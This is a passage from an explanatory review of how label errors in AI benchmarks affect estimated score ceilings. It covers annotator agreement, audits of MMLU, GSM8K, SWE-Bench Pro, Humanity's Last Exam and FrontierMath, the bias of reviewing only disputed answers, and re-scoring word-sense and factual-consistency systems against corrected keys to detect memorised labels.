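*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a method for correcting distorted soft labels using one ordinary label per item. The method sorts the items by their soft labels, then finds the rising sequence of probabilities that best fits the ordinary labels. The resulting estimate of the Bayes error approaches the true value as the data grow, provided the soft labels rank the items in the right order.

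Soft labels can be calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match the overall frequencies, and still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. If half the pictures in a collection are obviously cats and half are obviously dogs, soft labels of 50% cat for every picture are perfectly calibrated, but they give an estimated Bayes error of 50% when the true value is zero.

Having few annotators causes an error in the other direction. Suppose people split 60–40 on an item, so it should contribute 0.4 to the estimate. Three annotators will be unanimous 28% of the time, which makes the item look certain. Otherwise they will split two to one, so the item will contribute 0.24 on average instead of 0.4.

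*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* examined emotion labels for texts with an average of 3.4 annotators each. With seven emotion categories, the estimated minimum error ranged from 25.8% to 39.1% depending on the statistical method. The classifier's actual error was 38.8%, so it could have improved by as much as 13 percentage points or not at all, depending on which estimate is right.

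When the paper also corrected for careless annotation, its range of estimates widened. The share of the classifier's error that no model could remove was now between 38% and 103%. A share above 100% means that the classifier's error is below the supposed minimum. The paper treats this as a warning of a bad estimate, leaked test labels or mismatched scoring, not as evidence of superhuman performance. After further checks, its only firm claim was that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable.

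### When annotators make the same mistakes

Agreement, the certification method and Bayes error all start from annotators' answers, so all three can mislead when many annotators get the same items wrong. Suppose that 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions are misleading, and that each annotator is right 30% of the time on those and 95% of the time on the rest. The average annotator is 82% accurate, and two annotators agree on 84% of the items.

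With enough annotators, the majority vote will be wrong on nearly all the questions that mislead most people and right on nearly all the others. A model that has learned to predict the majority vote will therefore differ from a model that is always right almost only on the misleading questions.

| | Predicts the majority | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 100% |
| Agreement with one annotator | 90% | 82% |
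| Score against the majority vote | 100% | 80% |

The model that copies the majority is less accurate than the average annotator, but it scores higher than the annotators' agreement with each other. It also passes the certification test, because its score of 100% is above the annotators' upper bound of 91.7%. The perfect model fails both comparisons. The copying model exactly reaches the Bayes error of 10%, since Bayes error measures how well a classifier can predict what people will say.

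The certification method gets only the model's lower bound wrong here. The annotators' upper bound is still valid, although it is almost ten points above their real accuracy. Adding annotators doesn't help, because a larger vote removes independent mistakes but makes a shared mistake more likely to win. Discussion may not help either. *Estimating System Accuracy Using Fallible Expert Ratings* warns against assuming that raters who confer will agree on the correct answer.

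Annotators' mistakes can make a classifier's measured accuracy too high or too low, depending on the kind of mistake. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta found that measured accuracy was often too high when annotators overused one category, because the classifier learned to overuse it too. Random mistakes often made measured accuracy too low, because the classifier didn't learn them.

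A high kappa can hide random mistakes too. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* considers two annotators who agree on 900 of 1,000 items, for a kappa of 0.8. If annotators guess independently on hard items, as many as 125 of those agreements could be coincidences (at 95% confidence). With five annotators, the items on which all five agree can be much cleaner, even when kappa is only about 0.64. But this calculation assumes independent guessing, so it doesn't account for mistakes that all five make for the same reason.

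Xu and colleagues recommend checking their assumptions against a small set of true answers. But the set has to be fairly large to test the condition r ≥ m, because only items where the key is wrong provide evidence about it.

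## Audits of answer keys

To test how a model behaves on wrongly labelled items, researchers first have to find those items by auditing the benchmark. In an audit, reviewers decide whether each question they check is sound and whether the key has the right answer. A label-error ceiling is only as reliable as the audit behind it, and two audits of the same benchmark can report quite different error rates. These rates depend largely on which questions the reviewers checked, what they could see while judging, and how many of them had to object before a question counted as flawed.

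### MMLU-Redux

Gema and colleagues estimated how common flaws are in MMLU using MMLU-Redux, a random sample of 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, which 14 experts re-checked by hand. The selection did not depend on models' answers, so the sample can support an estimate for the whole benchmark.

The experts checked the wording of each question first, then the options, then how many options were correct. They compared the answer with the key only if exactly one option was correct. They recorded only the first fault they found in each question, so an unclear question with a wrong answer in the key counts as unclear and is left out of the 1.42% rate for wrong labels.

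To check a label, the experts searched the web for an exact copy of the question and its options on a credible site. If they found one, they used their own expertise to decide whether to accept the answer given there. If they found no copy, they looked for evidence in textbooks or on the websites of governments and bodies such as the World Health Organization. They marked any question they couldn't settle as needing more expertise.

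Sources sometimes conflicted. One MMLU question is about the perceived corruption of Ethiopia's political parties in 2013. Our World in Data seemed to confirm MMLU's answer, but Transparency International's survey contradicted it.

Gema and colleagues measured how well three annotators agreed on whether an item is flawed, in five subjects with many errors. Kappa was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but 0.71 in logical fallacies, 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. They gave no agreement figures for the other 52 subjects, including professional law, which accounts for much of the uncertainty about MMLU's ceiling.

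The errors cluster heavily, and the kind of error varies by subject:

| Subject | Flawed items per 100 | Wrong labels per 100 | Most common fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 33 | Wrong label (33) |
| Logical fallacies | 26 | 3 | Unclear question (14) |
| College chemistry | 25 | 21 | Wrong label (21) |
| Professional law | 18 | 2 | Several correct options (11) |
| Human sexuality | 17 | 2 | Unclear question (11) |
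| Business ethics | 14 | 0 | Unclear question (14) |
| Formal logic | 13 | 1 | Several correct options (9) |

The experts found no flaws in nine subjects. The sample contains 107 wrong labels, 54 of them in virology and college chemistry, so those two subjects are the most useful for testing whether a model repeats MMLU's wrong labels. One in seven of the sampled business ethics questions is flawed, but none has a wrong label, so that subject can't be used for this test.

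Virology is especially useful because many of its mislabeled questions are fairly easy, such as picking the description of a pandemic. Gema and colleagues suspect that the errors arose when the questions were copied from a textbook. A capable model is unlikely to get such a question wrong by accident, so if it gives the key's wrong answer, the key probably influenced it.

### Unclear questions and faulty graders

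Wrong labels are a minority of the faults that auditors find. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tried to produce "platinum" versions of fifteen older benchmarks, on which a perfect model could score 100%. They took a sample from most of the benchmarks, gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed badly written questions and corrected the key when a sound question had a wrong label.

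Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 of the 3,062 questions in the fourteen text benchmarks and corrected the answers to only 26. One removed problem has a farmer dividing 40 cows equally among "the twenty stalls" when there are only ten. Another problem, whose original answer was 2, states that someone has 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are; they corrected the answer. They removed 193 of the 750 questions in the three reading-comprehension benchmarks, largely because nobody could list every acceptable answer. They also removed 352 of the 600 questions in the fifteenth benchmark, which asks about photographs.

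An audit's headline figure can include badly written problems as well as wrong answers in the key, which affects any ceiling calculated from it. Of the 300 GSM8K problems in the sample, 27 (9%) were faulty, but only one was a sound problem with a wrong answer in the key. Some of the other 26 may also have had wrong answers, since Vendrow and colleagues removed badly written problems without correcting them.

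A correct answer can also lose the point when the grader, the program or model that compares answers with the key, marks it wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review six physics benchmarks. The audit covered 100 questions from each of the three benchmarks that drew on public exercises and exams. The original graders had rejected the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 152 of these 300 questions. The reviewers attributed 91 of the rejections to the grader, 57 to faults in the benchmark and only four to errors by the model.

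In one of the grader's mistakes, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the key gave it as √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grader compared how they were written and gave no credit. One of the faulty questions asked for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or a speed, yet the key listed 33 nanoseconds as the answer.

The model was not at fault in 148 of the 152 rejections (97%). That percentage covers only rejected answers, so it is not an error rate for the benchmarks. The reviewers found faults in 57 of the 300 questions (19%), but they did not look for faults in the 148 questions where the grader had accepted the answer.

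For two benchmarks that experts had written from scratch, the reviewers checked every question in the audited set, so the fault rates do not depend on which questions the model missed. The reviewers were asked to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, if there was one. They found faults in 30 of 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and in 21 of 56 in CritPt, a set of research-level problems. Only one reviewer examined each problem, so these rates depend on individual judgement.

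Coding benchmarks use hidden tests instead of an answer key, and a program earns the point if it passes them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which asks models to make changes to real software projects. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, and this review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the 731. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

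The faults can make a score too low or too high. Some tests require details missing from the instructions, so they reject working programs. Others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

The best score that OpenAI mentions is 80.3%, which is surprisingly high for a benchmark with this many broken tasks. By the engineers' count, 65.9% of the tasks are sound and 9.4% have weak tests as their main fault, so a model that passed every task in both groups would score 75.3%. The other five points must come from tasks with different faults, and the model must have passed at least a fifth of those. It might have worked out the missing details from the surrounding code or seen the original fix in its training data. The engineers may also have been too strict. With the agents' lower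 count, 3.6 points are still unexplained.

### How the reviewing rule changes the error rate

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Its makers required question writers to show that leading models got each question wrong. That rule tends to let wrong labels in, because a model that correctly answers a wrongly labelled question appears to have failed it. The makers also told reviewers that they didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

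FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, used human experts and its own software to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It found that about 29% (±3.7 percentage points) had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

One question is how long an opened single-dose ampoule stays usable in a sterile environment, and the key's answer is one hour. FutureHouse concluded that the one-hour limit applies only to vials and that pharmacists should use an ampoule immediately. It suspected the mistake came from a misleading slide in an online presentation. AI research tools that find the same slide often give the same wrong answer, so they match the key without having seen the key itself.

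The makers responded by reviewing a biology, chemistry and health subset themselves, and found that experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of the questions. They added that the figure would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. The reviewing rule could therefore account for seven of the eleven percentage points between the two estimates. The rest could come from sampling error, the different selection of questions, or FutureHouse's use of published literature as the standard.

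The reported error rate depends heavily on how many reviewers must object before a question is counted as flawed. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's questions are flawed and three reviewers check each one independently. Each reviewer notices a real flaw 70% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound question 5% of the time. If one objection is enough, the reviewers flag 97% of the flawed questions but also 14% of the sound ones, and the reported error rate is 22.6%. If two must object, they flag 78% of the flawed questions and less than 1% of the sound ones, and the reported rate is 8.5%.

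Requiring two objections before rejecting a label is safer for estimating the ceiling, because wrongly rejected labels make the estimate too low. But a researcher who wants to find as many wrong labels as possible might start with the single-objection rule and then examine the disputed questions more closely.

AI reviewers differ in the same way. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, a data set in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies. A statistical filter picked out 450 suspicious pairs from the 8,552 in the test set, and three AI models judged whether the human choice in each was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of these choices wrong. At least two of the models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in their confidence threshold for calling a label wrong.

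### Reviewing only the answers that don't match the key

Reviewing every question takes a lot of work, so auditors often review only those where a model's answer differs from the key, since wrong labels should be more common there. A serious drawback is that nobody reviews a question when the model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 items, 50 have wrong labels. A model gets 40 of the 950 correctly labelled items wrong. On the 50 mislabelled items, it gives the key's answer 20 times and the true answer 30 times.

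| | Items | Raw score | After one-sided review | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound item, model right | 910 | 910 | 910 | 910 |
| Sound item, model wrong | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong label, model gives the true answer | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong label, model gives the key's answer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 930 | 960 | 940 |

The reviewers examine only the 70 answers that differ from the key. They correctly uphold the key on 40 and side with the model on 30, which raises the score from 930 to 960. But the model is right on only 940 items. The new score still includes 20 items on which the model and the key give the same wrong answer, and the reviewers never saw those.

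The raw score differs from the true score by e(m − r), where e is again the share of wrong labels, m the match rate on them and r the share of them on which the model gives the true answer. One-sided review adds er, so

score after one-sided review = true score + em

The reviewed score is too high by exactly the share of items on which the model repeated a wrong label. In the example, review moves the score from one point too low to two points too high. One-sided review makes the score more accurate only if r is more than twice m, that is, if the model answers correctly where the key is wrong more than twice as often as it repeats the key's mistakes.

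One-sided review overstates accuracy most for models that have copied the key. Suppose a second model also gets 910 sound items right but gives the key's wrong answer on all 50 of the others. Its raw score is 960, and one-sided review doesn't change it because the only rejected answers are real mistakes. The two models tie at 96%, although the first is right 94% of the time and the second only 91%, because one-sided review accepts both the true answer and the key's answer to every wrongly labelled question.

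The same problem occurs in medical research, in a practice called discrepant analysis. To evaluate a new test for an infection, a laboratory compares it with an older, imperfect test. The laboratory uses a third, better test only where the first two disagree, and assumes that both are right where they agree. If both miss the same infection, the error goes unnoticed and the new test's result is counted as correct. Statisticians criticised the practice in the 1990s, when laboratories used it to evaluate DNA-based tests for chlamydia. In a benchmark audit, the answer key corresponds to the older test, the model to the new one and the reviewer to the third.

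Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their count is therefore a lower bound. They reduced the problem by using several models, since a wrong label goes undetected only if every model matches it. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces an Arabic language model, describes an audit with the same weakness. The developers removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%) from their Arabic benchmarks, but note that the method can't detect defects in items that all the selected models answer correctly. Adding models helps less than it might because models often share mistakes.

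Ansari and colleagues' physics audit also relied on one-sided review for four of its six benchmarks. In those four, the graders had accepted GPT-5.6-Sol's answers on 252 questions and rejected them on 250, and the physicists reviewed only the 250. In one of the four, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers removed 86 faulty questions and kept 116. The grader had accepted an answer to 104 of the questions they kept. If some of the 104 have wrong labels that the model matched, they are still in the corrected benchmark.

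Removing the disputed questions distorts the score less than awarding points for them. If the reviewers in the example had removed the 30 items on which the model was right and the key wrong, the model would have scored 930 out of 970, or 95.9%, close to its real accuracy of 95.8% on the sound items. But an audit restricted to rejected answers still can't measure how often the model repeats wrong labels, because the 20 items that could show this are among those the reviewers never checked.

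A rise in scores after cleaning is hard to interpret without knowing how the auditors chose which questions to remove. Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* summarises an audit of GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro, three benchmarks of difficult questions. It reports that up to 12% of the questions were broken and that the best models scored about 98% after the benchmarks were cleaned, but it doesn't name the auditor or explain how the review worked. Removing questions that strong models miss would raise their scores even if the questions were sound, so these figures are not a reliable basis for a ceiling on scores.

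Auditors can remedy this by also reviewing some of the answers that match the key. *From Small to Large* (2026) did this for a medical benchmark. Its auditor, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, checked 612 questions: 445 on which four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve answered as the key did. The researchers shuffled the groups together and hid the models' answers. The auditor first chose its own answer and then judged the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, examined every objection.

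The second reviewer upheld 125 of the 136 objections. Of the upheld objections, 60 concerned questions on which the leading models disagreed, and at least 59 concerned questions that every model had missed. At most six concerned the 60 questions that every model had answered as the key did. Flaws were much rarer in this last group, at 10% or less, but the sample was too small to show whether they were rare enough to ignore.

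Land and Bikel's check of their statistical method had similar results, with 81% of flagged items mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Even 3% can be a lot of items, since most of a benchmark goes unflagged.

Estimating how many wrong labels a model matched takes a fairly large sample. In the example above, 20 of the 930 answers that match the key are wrong. If auditors check 200 of the 930 at random, they will find about four, which scales up to an estimate of about 20. But the margin of error is about 17, so they could easily conclude that the model matched almost none of the wrong labels, or nearly twice as many as it did.

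### Mistakes in the audits themselves

Expert reviewers disagree with each other too. In the physics audit, 54 of the 250 rejected answers had only one reviewer. The other 196 had two, who disagreed on 56 of them. Most of these disputes were about whether to blame the benchmark or the grader, which doesn't affect the number of model errors, but in 22 cases one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. After a third review settled all the disputes, only 12 of the 250 rejections counted as model errors. That number is so small that a few different decisions would change it considerably.

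These reviewers also saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review before giving their verdicts. A fluent but mistaken solution could have persuaded some of them that the key was wrong. The engineers who checked SWE-Bench Pro were better protected against this because they formed their own view from the task, the tests and the reference solution before reading the automated analysis.

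Reviewers can also miss errors, sometimes most of them. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives an original estimate that 7% of the problems were faulty. In a second review of a random subsample, Epoch AI found errors in about 5% of problems. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month, the group corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These 147 problems made up 42% of the benchmark.

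Random sampling could not have prevented this. It makes the reviewed problems representative, but it doesn't help reviewers notice an error in a problem that takes a specialist hours or days to solve. The earlier figures would have put FrontierMath's ceiling above 90%. The later figure of 42% suggests that the ceiling may have been far lower, although that figure includes every kind of error, not just wrong answers.

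AI reviewers have become much more useful for these audits. In 2024, Gema and colleagues tested whether models could find the flaws that their experts had found in MMLU. Claude 3 Opus, given paragraphs from Wikipedia, caught about 83% of them but also flagged many sound questions. By 2026, AI reviewers were finding errors in FrontierMath that mathematicians had overlooked.

AI auditors bring a new risk because they may share the mistakes of the models they are checking. In the medical audit, at least eight of the twelve models agreed on an answer that differed from the key on 94 questions. The reviewers rejected the key on 59 of these, and on 45 the second reviewer's own answer matched the models'. The key may have been wrong on all 45, or the reviewer and the models may have learned the same misconceptions. The researchers released the disputed questions so that clinicians could decide.

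Audit reports also contain ordinary mistakes. Gema and colleagues write in one place that 30% of the virology questions have wrong labels, but their table lists 33 in 100. Vendrow and colleagues mention errors in 5% of GSM8K in their introduction, but their counts come to 9%. A difference of that size matters when someone uses the figure to calculate a ceiling on scores.

OpenAI audited the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, found serious problems, and encouraged developers to switch to the newer SWE-Bench Pro. It retracted that recommendation after auditing SWE-Bench Pro and finding many broken tasks there too.

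Repairs can introduce new errors. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, includes extra options that a language model wrote to be wrong, and some of them turned out to be correct. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes a similar problem in the researchers' own software for a different kind of audit, which rewords safety questions and measures whether models' scores change. In some tests the program recorded the new wording but sent the model the original question, so rewording could have no effect. The fix for this introduced another bug. The program looked for answers only among the model's most probable next words and treated any other answer as impossible, and the measured effect of rewording came out as exactly zero. The bug was not apparent from the final figures, and Li and colleagues found it only because they inspected the underlying probabilities.

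## Scoring the same answers against corrected labels

After an audit corrects a benchmark's answer key, researchers can re-score a model's original answers. Only the key changes, so any change in the score comes from the labels. Researchers don't have to run the model again, so differences in prompts or test software can't affect the comparison.

Only the relabelled items can move the score. An answer that matches the new label gains a point, and an answer that matches the old label loses one. Any other answer was wrong before and still is. If e is the relabelled share of the benchmark, and r and m are the model's rates of giving the new and the old label there, then

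new score − old score = e(r − m)

A model with better judgement gives the new label more often than the old one, so its score rises. A model that memorised the old key, or learned the labelling habits behind it, tends to give the old label, so its score falls.

A model's total score can rise under the corrected labels even if it has copied many of the wrong ones. This happens, for example, when it gives the new label on 55% of the relabelled items and the old, wrong label on 40%, so it is better to count gains and losses separately. A gain may also have explanations other than judgement. The model may have seen the corrected labels in training, or it may make the same mistakes as the people who corrected them.

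### Three keys for the same 4,861 words

The fullest recent example comes from word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) re-scored eleven systems on 4,861 words in context. For each word, a system picks one of the senses listed in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary.

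The oldest key comes from a benchmark that Raganato and colleagues assembled in 2017 from earlier competitions. Maru and colleagues published a corrected version in 2022, which Philippov and colleagues later corrected again. Philippov's team had eight variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answer all 4,917 items in the 2022 version and flagged the 363 on which at least six variants answered differently from the label. Three professional lexicographers reviewed the flagged items independently, without knowing which sense was the old label or which one a model had chosen. If two of them chose the same sense, it became the label.

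The lexicographers changed 211 labels and upheld 96. The other 56 items were removed from the benchmark because no sense received two votes or because at least two reviewers found that none could be chosen. In a sentence about talks over "the past week", for example, the lexicographers changed the 2022 key's label for "week" from seven days starting on a Sunday to any seven consecutive days.

| System | 2017 key | 2022 key | 2026 key | Total change |
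|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 | +10.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 | +9.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 | +9.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.2 | 88.1 | 90.7 | +8.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 81.8 | 87.2 | 89.4 | +7.6 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 | −1.4 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 | +3.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.2 | 81.0 | 82.7 | +6.5 |
| ESCHER | 77.7 | 80.8 | 81.4 | +3.7 |
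| BEM | 76.6 | 79.3 | 79.7 | +3.1 |
| Most frequent sense | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 | +2.7 |

SANDWiCH, ConSeC, ESCHER and BEM are supervised systems, which means that their developers trained them for this task on text in which people had labelled the senses. The last row is a simple rule that always picks the sense WordNet lists as most common. The other six are general language models. (A safety filter blocked Claude Fable 5 on 297 items, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered those instead.)

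SANDWiCH ranks first on the 2017 key, about a point ahead of the best language models, but sixth on the 2026 key, more than ten points behind GPT-5.5. It also ranks sixth on the 2022 key, which GPT-5.5 could not have influenced because Maru and colleagues published it years before the model existed.

Both sets of corrected labels have weaknesses as evidence. The 2022 labels were public before the newest models were trained, so those models could have gained under them by memorising them. No model in the table could have memorised the 2026 labels, which did not exist when the models were trained, but GPT-5.5 helped decide which labels the lexicographers would reconsider.

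### Why SANDWiCH lost points

Both corrections raised every other system's score, but the 2026 correction lowered SANDWiCH's by 0.9 points, or about 44 items. Since only 211 labels changed, SANDWiCH must have given the old label on between 21% and 60% of those items.

SANDWiCH may have memorised the test sentences and their labels, which have been public for years. A system that had done so would lose points when the labels changed. SANDWiCH may instead have learned the habits of the people who labelled its training text. A third possibility is that its developers compared several versions and kept the one that scored best on the old labels, which would favour a version that happened to make the same errors as those labels.

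The results of the other supervised systems make the explanation from habits fairly plausible. ConSeC and BEM each gave the old label on 79 of the 211 relabelled items, or 37%. Their scores still rose because they gave the new label on 113 and 95 of them, respectively. SANDWiCH could have lost 44 points by leaning only somewhat further towards the old labels than they did.

A score can drop slightly under corrected labels even if the model has no knowledge of the test items. Philippov and colleagues also scored the answers after merging WordNet's senses into broader concepts. On that measure, the 2026 correction lowered the scores of SANDWiCH, BEM, ESCHER and the most-frequent-sense rule, which ignores the sentence a word appears in and so can't have memorised any test sentences.

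The choice of items probably made SANDWiCH's second loss larger. Lexicographers could change a label only if GPT-5.5's answer differed from it, so SANDWiCH couldn't gain on items where GPT-5.5's answer matched a wrong label and its own didn't. This can't explain the half-point SANDWiCH lost on the 2022 key.

Philippov and colleagues note the fall as an exception but give no specific cause. Their general explanation is that supervised systems still share many of the old key's errors, while the language models mostly don't. This fits their finding that supervised systems improve after retraining on relabelled text, but it doesn't show whether SANDWiCH learned the old labelling habits or memorised the old answers. Testing it on new sentences labelled in the old style would help, because it couldn't have memorised their errors and could match them only by habit.

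### A test for memorisation

Philippov and colleagues use the 211 relabelled items to test whether language models had memorised the published 2022 labels. A model that had memorised them would keep giving them as answers, so it should lose points when the labels change. The table shows how the correction changed the grades of four systems.

| System | Gained | Lost | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
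| GPT-5.5 | 190 | 5 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 177 | 17 | 17 |
| ConSeC | 113 | 79 | 19 |
| BEM | 95 | 79 | 37 |

GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost five. According to the paper, this is evidence, though not proof, that the model was choosing senses competently rather than repeating stored labels.

The 190 gains are evidence of competence. The lexicographers could have upheld the old labels or chosen some other sense, and GPT-5.5 could not have memorised the corrected labels because nobody had written them yet. The reviewing software highlighted senses that earlier annotators or models had marked as plausible, which may have drawn the reviewers' attention to GPT-5.5's choice. But it usually highlighted the old label too, so the reviewers had no obvious reason to prefer the model's sense.

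The five losses are much weaker evidence because the selection rule kept their number low. The lexicographers saw an item only if at least six of the eight GPT-5.5 variants disagreed with its label. If GPT-5.5 had memorised a wrong label, most of the variants would have repeated it, and the lexicographers would never have seen the item.

Suppose an answer key has 400 wrong labels. A model has memorised 200 of them and gives the true answer on the other 200. If a panel of variants of this model flags only the second 200, and reviewers correct them all, the model gains 200 points and loses none, although it has memorised half of the key's errors.

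GPT-5.5 matched only about 13 of the 96 labels that the lexicographers upheld, which shows how strongly the selection rule favoured items where it disagreed with the key, whether or not the key was right. It scored 66.1% on all 307 reviewed items that stayed in the benchmark, or about 203 correct answers, and 190 of those were on relabelled items. Its low number of losses on the relabelled items reflects the same rule.

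Those upheld labels also affect whether GPT-5.5 can be said to have better judgement than the 2022 key. Where the two differed on reviewed items, GPT-5.5 was right 190 times and the key about 83 times. GPT-5.5 also disagrees with about 110 labels that the lexicographers never reviewed. If all of those labels are right, GPT-5.5 and the 2022 key were right about equally often where they differed. Scored against the 2026 key, the 2022 key gets 95.7% and GPT-5.5 gets 95.6%. GPT-5.5 is ahead only if some of the unreviewed labels are wrong, which is likely but unproven.

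### Models outside the panel and the missing random sample

Results from models that did not help choose the items are a better test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out after the items were flagged, so its answers could not have affected the selection. If it had memorised the 2022 key, it should have repeated many of the 211 wrong labels, but it repeated 17 (8%). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also not on the panel, had a net gain equal to about 65% of the relabelled items.

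These results make it unlikely that either model had memorised the whole key. They provide less evidence about partial memorisation, because different developers train on much of the same public text, and every model is more likely to memorise a sentence that appears with its label on many websites. The selection left out the wrong labels that GPT-5.5 repeats, so it may also have left out many of those that Claude and Gemini repeat.

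Philippov and colleagues also checked the unreviewed labels against five model families outside the panel. The five unanimously disagreed with only 16 of the 4,554 labels, and at least four of them disagreed with 51. This suggests that there remain few obvious errors of the kind strong models reject. But like one-sided review, this check can't detect a wrong label that all these models also give as their answer.

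Checking the labels on a random sample of the unreviewed items would fill this gap. GPT-5.5 matches the old label on about 4,440 of the unreviewed items. If 2% of those labels are wrong, the model matches another 89 wrong labels. Its match rate on wrong labels would then be about 31%, compared with 2% on the relabelled items, and its true accuracy would be 93.8%.

If lexicographers reviewed a random 500 of these 4,440 items, they should find about ten wrong labels at that rate. If they found none, the rate would probably be below 0.6%, which would limit the match rate on wrong labels to about 13%. A few hundred reviews would therefore provide much better evidence about memorisation than the five losses do, although a repeated error could still come from habit or a tempting wrong sense. The researchers acknowledge the lack of a random sample in the paper's limitations section and intend to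 collect one.

### Label errors in factual consistency tests

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) re-scored nine models on a different task, which was to judge whether a piece of text, such as a summary, is factually consistent with its source. Language models also scored higher on the corrected labels here, while systems trained on the data scored lower. To find wrong labels in the four data sets, the researchers combined the answers of four language models, each using four prompts, on 640 test examples. Two of the researchers then judged the examples where the combined answer differed from the original label, without seeing either one. They found 84 wrong labels, or 13% of the examples.

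GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% on the corrected labels. The accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the same data sets, fell from 76% to 73%. When they ranked the models by how well each one's confidence separated consistent texts from inconsistent ones, GPT-4 moved from third to first and DeBERTa-v3 from second to eighth.

Since each example has only two possible labels, the accuracy figures are enough to estimate the match rate on wrong labels. Whenever a model doesn't give the new label, it must have given the old one, so r = 1 − m and

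new score − old score = e(1 − 2m)

The correction changed 13% of the labels. GPT-4's answers matched about 12% of the wrong labels, and DeBERTa-v3's matched about 61%. Another version of DeBERTa, first trained on a related reasoning task, scored 87% against both the original and corrected labels, so its answers matched about half of the wrong ones.

DeBERTa-v3's result is a clearer sign of learned labelling habits than SANDWiCH's. The researchers trained it on examples that did not overlap with the test set, so it did not learn the test answers during that training. It was right 73% of the time, so it would have repeated about 27% of the wrong labels if its mistakes were unrelated to the annotators'. It repeated more than twice as many, though part of the difference could be because the mislabelled examples were unusually hard.

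GPT-4's low rate is harder to interpret because GPT-4 was one of the four models that chose which examples to review. GPT-4o, which was not in that group, gained almost as much, rising from 74% to 83%, but it is closely related to GPT-4. Nahum and colleagues argue that memorisation would have worked against their findings, since a model that had stored the data sets would repeat the errors instead of exposing them. This is a good defence of the errors they found, but it doesn't rule out that the models had memorised others, because the researchers kept the original label wherever the group agreed with it.

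### When corrections change the rankings

Correcting the labels reverses the order of two models only if the lower-scoring model gains on the other by more than the original gap. SANDWiCH led the top language models by only about a point, so it fell behind them when the 2022 correction raised their scores by more than six points and lowered its own.

The order of the three leading language models depends on the key. Claude Fable 5 is slightly ahead on the 2017 key, Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 2022 key and GPT-5.5 on the 2026 key. These differences are too small to establish a winner. For example, GPT-5.5's lead over Claude on the 2026 key is 0.39 points, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.95.

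The selection of items could also have produced GPT-5.5's lead. Philippov and colleagues respond that Claude is ahead on the 307 reviewed items, with 68.1% to GPT-5.5's 66.1%. But GPT-5.5 is ahead on the relabelled items, by 190 to 177. Claude's advantage comes from the 96 items whose labels were upheld, where it matched about 32 labels and GPT-5.5 about 13. GPT-5.5 was bound to do badly on those because its disagreements with the labels had put the items under review. Claude's lead on the 307 items therefore doesn't rule out a bias towards GPT-5.5 in the new labels.

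Correcting a small part of a benchmark can move a model far up the rankings. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranked third lowest on GSM8K before Vendrow and colleagues revised the benchmark, and second highest afterwards. When models have nearly the same score, losing a few more points than the others on faulty questions can put a strong model near the bottom.

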